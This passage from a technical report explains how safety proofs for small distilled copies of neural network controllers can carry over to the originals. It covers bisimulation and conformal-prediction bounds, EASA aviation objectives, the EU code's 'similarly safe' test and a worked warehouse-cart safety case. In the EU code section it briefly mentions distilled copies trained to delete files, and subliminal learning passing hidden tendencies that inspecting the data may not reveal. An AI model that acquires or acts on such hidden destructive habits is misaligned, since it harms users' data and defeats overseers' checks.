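When an exact copy would be too large, a developer can accept a small difference and prove how small it is. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, do this by joining the two networks into one:

1. Feed the same input to both networks, side by side.
2. If one has fewer layers, add layers to it that pass the numbers on unchanged.
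3. Add a final layer that subtracts one network's outputs from the other's.
4. Use a reachability tool to find a range that contains every output of the joined network. The largest value in that range is ε.
5. Verify the small network with the unsafe region enlarged by ε on all sides. If it never enters the enlarged region, the large network never enters the original one.

They tried this on 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, using copies with two layers of ten neurons. The property was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

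| Result with the copy | Networks | Range of ε | What checking the original showed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 18 | 0.001 to 0.025 | All safe |
| Undecided | 6 | 0.037 to 0.184 | All safe |
| Undecided | 3 | 0.002 to 0.007 | All unsafe |

In the six safe but undecided cases, the copy was too far from the original for the method to prove the original safe. In the other three undecided cases, the copies were close to their originals, but the originals violated the property. The method can only show that the original is safe, so "undecided" may mean either a loose bound or an unsafe network.

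Xiang and Shao say that the copies cut total verification time significantly. Checking all 27 copies took about 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But a developer would still have to check the nine undecided originals, which include the slowest ones and took 1,792 seconds in total, so using the copies reduces the total time by about a fifth. Finding ε also requires analysing the large network, because the joined network contains the whole original. This effort makes more sense if the developer can reuse the same ε for several properties over the same inputs.

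The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a randomly generated network with five layers of 50 neurons, Xiang and Shao trained a copy with two layers of ten and got a bound of ε = 26.

### A statistical bound

Neither method is practical for a controller that works from camera images, which can have thousands of inputs. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, give up on a proof of the difference and estimate it from samples. Their teacher sees an image of the cart-pole, pendulum or mountain car. Their copies are small networks that receive the position, speed and so on directly. The method goes like this:

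1. Run the teacher from many starting states and train a copy to match its actions. At the same time, keep the copy's output from changing sharply between nearby states, which makes it easier to verify.
2. Use a reachability tool to calculate a region containing every state that the copy could reach.
3. Divide the starting states into small squares. In each one, run the teacher and the copy from the same 60 random starts, and record the largest distance between the two runs at any moment.
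4. Sort the 60 distances and take the 58th smallest.
5. Enlarge the copy's region by that distance. If the enlarged region lies inside the goal at the end of the run, call the teacher safe from those starts.
6. Where the teacher succeeds in simulation but the method can't confirm it, use smaller squares or train better copies, and try again.

Step 4 uses *conformal prediction*. If a 61st run begins from a start drawn in the same way as the other 60, its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 61, so the chance that it is among the smallest 58 is at least 58/61, or 95%. This works for any teacher and any copy, however complicated, and needs no assumption about how the distances are spread.

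Step 3 measures the gap over the whole run, so we don't need to multiply a small error by the number of steps. Geng and colleagues also tried bounding the difference between single actions and using the reachability tool to compute the consequences. The table gives the share of truly safe starting regions that each method confirmed, where "truly safe" means that ten simulated runs all succeeded.

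| Task | Sampling the teacher, no copy | Copies, bound on whole runs | Copies, bound on single actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 66% | 79% | 41% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 27% |
| Cart-pole | 67% | 75% | 72% |

These figures are for several copies, each covering part of the starting states. With a single copy, the pendulum figures fall to 47% and 6%. When the whole-run method with several copies classified a region as safe, the classification was correct at least 97.9% of the time.

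The 95% figure is weaker than the exhaustive guarantee that formal verification normally gives, as Geng and colleagues accept. It applies to a start drawn at random, so one start in 20 may lead the teacher outside the enlarged region, though not necessarily into danger. It also assumes that starts in real use follow the same distribution as the samples.

High confidence also requires many runs. The ranking argument needs at least 19 runs to give a finite bound at 95% confidence. To reduce the chance that the bound is wrong to 1 in 100,000, it would need about 100,000 runs in every square, and the developer might as well use those runs to test the teacher directly.

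### Shipping the original with a copy as evidence

In all three methods the developer can deploy the original, so the copy can be a poor controller as long as it stays close enough to the original for the transfer rule to work. These methods are attractive when the original performs much better than any copy a solver can handle, or when the original works from images and nobody can verify it directly.

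A developer has to prove more to ship the original than to ship the copy. The proof that would be enough for the copy must hold with room to spare, and the developer must also bound the difference between the two models. The bound applies only to that pair, so the developer needs a new one after retraining the original. Exact conversion is clearly worth doing for a small network, but for larger ones the evidence so far supports the approach only over short runs or with modest confidence.

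### Aviation rules for the trained and the installed model

A developer who ships the copy still has part of the problem, because the model that comes out of training is rarely the file that runs on the machine. Engineers convert it to another format, round its numbers to save memory and compile it for a particular chip. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, treats the trained model and the deployed one as different models, and Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning has separate objectives for each.

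| Objective | Subject | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-06 | Trained model | Record any later optimisation, such as removing connections, and assess its effect on behaviour |
| LM-10 | Trained model | Verify the model's behaviour against its requirements |
| IMP-06 | Conversion | Verify that no conversion step has damaged the properties that should survive it |
| IMP-11 | Installed model | Verify its behaviour against the requirements again, on the target hardware and connected to the other subsystems, including the sensors |

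For IMP-06, EASA expects developers to need special techniques such as formal methods. Rerunning the original test set could easily miss a change that affects only a few states. Under LM-13, which concerns robustness, EASA notes that formal methods currently seem limited to local checks.

Christensen and colleagues argue that their Safety Nets meet LM-10 and IMP-11 by construction, because they agree with the original collision avoidance table at every grid point. The argument is convincing for LM-10 if the table is the right specification. It is less convincing for IMP-11 because they trained and timed the networks on a workstation, and comparing the networks with the table there doesn't test an aircraft's computer or its connections to the sensors.

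EASA also has two objectives for *surrogate models*, which approximate detailed physical simulations but need less computation. Under SU-01, the developer records how accurate the detailed simulation is. Under SU-02, the developer identifies and reduces the uncertainty added by the approximation, because the surrogate is "another step away from reality". The same reasoning applies to a copied policy when the only evidence for it is its resemblance to the teacher. However, EASA allows a surrogate's test data to come entirely from the detailed simulation. Testing a copied policy only against its teacher's outputs would measure only fidelity, and the copy could pass by repeating the teacher's mistakes.

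The paper also explains how changes affect existing evidence. If a developer moves an approved model to new hardware, most of the training evidence remains valid, but the implementation objectives apply again. If the developer updates the model with a newer version of the training software, the training objectives apply again too.

The rules are still changing. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, which is how most of the teachers in this field learn, and systems that operate with nobody present. Christensen and colleagues report that LM-10 reappears almost word for word as SU-LM-11, and that SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 cover the same material as IMP-11. EASA is basing its binding rules on Issue 02, according to its description of the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Avionics and Testing Innovations'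 *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out a general framework, and that EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

The industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. SAE now numbers it ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324, but StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it under its older number, AS6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. A companion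 report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. A developer who wants to certify a copied policy today therefore has no finished standard to follow.

### Similar models under the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with much larger models and asks for much weaker evidence of similarity. Its safety chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one particular risk at a time. The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and the developer must know it well. There are three main conditions:

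- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A developer who meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. A distilled or compressed version of an assessed model could qualify, but only if that version passes the comparison itself.

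The benchmark condition makes sense for harms that require skill. A copy that is worse at chemistry than its teacher is unlikely to be more help to someone making a weapon. The condition works less well for harms that come from bad habits. The deletion-prone copies that Dang and colleagues trained needed no special ability to destroy files. Compression might also weaken a model's safeguards along with its abilities, so a copy that scores lower could be riskier. The third condition covers both cases only if the developer knows about the difference, and subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that inspecting the training data would reveal it. The conditions help a developer decide how much to test, but they don't give a bound over all inputs, so the transfer rule doesn't apply.

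### A worked argument for one copy

Suppose a warehouse cart drives towards a wall and has to stop before it. A developer has distilled a large network into a small tree. (The cart and all its numbers are invented.) Every half second, the cart's computer reads the distance to the wall and the speed, and follows these rules:

1. If the speed is above 3.5 metres per second, brake.
2. Otherwise, if the distance is at least 7.5 metres, accelerate.
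3. Otherwise, if the distance is at least 1.6 metres and the speed is at most 1 metre per second, accelerate.
4. Otherwise, brake.

The *claim* is that, in this warehouse, this file will never drive this type of cart into the wall. It identifies the file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, because "the model" could mean the network, the tree or any of several converted versions.

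The *specification* makes the claim precise: if the cart starts at rest, its distance from the wall, x, is always at least its stopping distance. It doesn't cover people, shelves or reversing. It also permits a cart that never reaches its destination, so the developer has to test performance separately.

The *environment evidence* comes next. The proof will assume that the brakes slow the cart by at least 1.5 metres per second squared, that the cart never accelerates at more than 1 metre per second squared, and that the readings are off by at most 0.1 metres and 0.05 metres per second. The developer makes 300 test stops with the heaviest load on a wet floor, and the lowest deceleration is 1.8. With 95% confidence, 300 stops can show only that fewer than about 1% of stops fall below 1.5. To claim more, the developer needs many more stops or an engineering argument about the brakes. This is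 probably the weakest part of the case, and a better solver wouldn't strengthen it.

The *proof* is short enough to do by hand. At speed v, the cart needs at most v²/3 metres to stop, so the condition to preserve is x ≥ v²/3. Braking preserves it, as it did for the cart with a runtime monitor, so only the two rules that accelerate need checking. The worst case for each is the shortest distance and highest speed that the readings allow.

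| Rule | Worst true state | State half a second later | Distance needed to stop | Room to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.4 m, 3.55 m/s | 5.5 m, 4.05 m/s | 5.47 m | 0.03 m |
| 3 | 1.5 m, 1.05 m/s | 0.85 m, 1.55 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.05 m |

Both rules pass, so the condition holds after every step and the cart never hits the wall. The condition also holds between readings, since an accelerating cart has the least room at the end of the half second. The calculation ignores brake delay, which a real argument would have to include.

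*Conversion to the final file* can undo this. Suppose the conversion tool stores each threshold in one byte, in steps of 0.25. Three of the four distinct thresholds are unaffected, but 1.6 becomes 1.5. The cart may now accelerate when it is actually 1.4 metres from the wall and moving at 1.05 metres per second. Half a second later it has 0.75 metres left but needs 0.80 to stop. If the brakes are as weak as the proof allows, it hits the wall at about 0.4 metres per second.

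The developer should read the thresholds back from the final file and repeat the proof with them. Here the proof would fail, and changing the threshold to 1.75 would repair it. A test that compared the two versions on random states could miss this problem, because they would probably agree on almost all of them. The developer should then run the file on the cart's own computer with readings just above and below each threshold, to check that the software applies the rules as written.

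*Monitoring* checks the assumptions while the cart is in use. The cart records how quickly it slows at each stop, compares two distance sensors, and checks for any speed above 4.05 metres per second, which the proof rules out. If a check fails, the cart stops and stays stopped until someone has looked at it. EASA's Issue 02 similarly calls for systems that can detect inputs outside their intended range, and for records that let investigators reconstruct what happened.

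Finally, the developer writes down in advance *what would withdraw the claim*:

| Event | What the developer has to redo |
| --- | --- |
| A stop weaker than 1.5 m/s² | The brake tests, and the proof with a lower figure |
| Heavier loads or a new floor | The brake tests |
| Distance sensors that disagree by more than 0.2 m | The sensor tests, and perhaps the proof |
| A new file, compiler or onboard computer | The conversion checks, and the proof if any threshold has changed |
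| An error in the proof or in the tool that checked it | The proof |
| A collision with the wall, or a speed above 4.05 m/s | The whole argument, until the developer finds which part was wrong |

The list does not include retraining the teacher or discovering that it was unsafe, because no step of the argument relies on the teacher. The developer would still need separate evidence about anything the claim does not cover, such as whether the cart tends to stop where it blocks an aisle.
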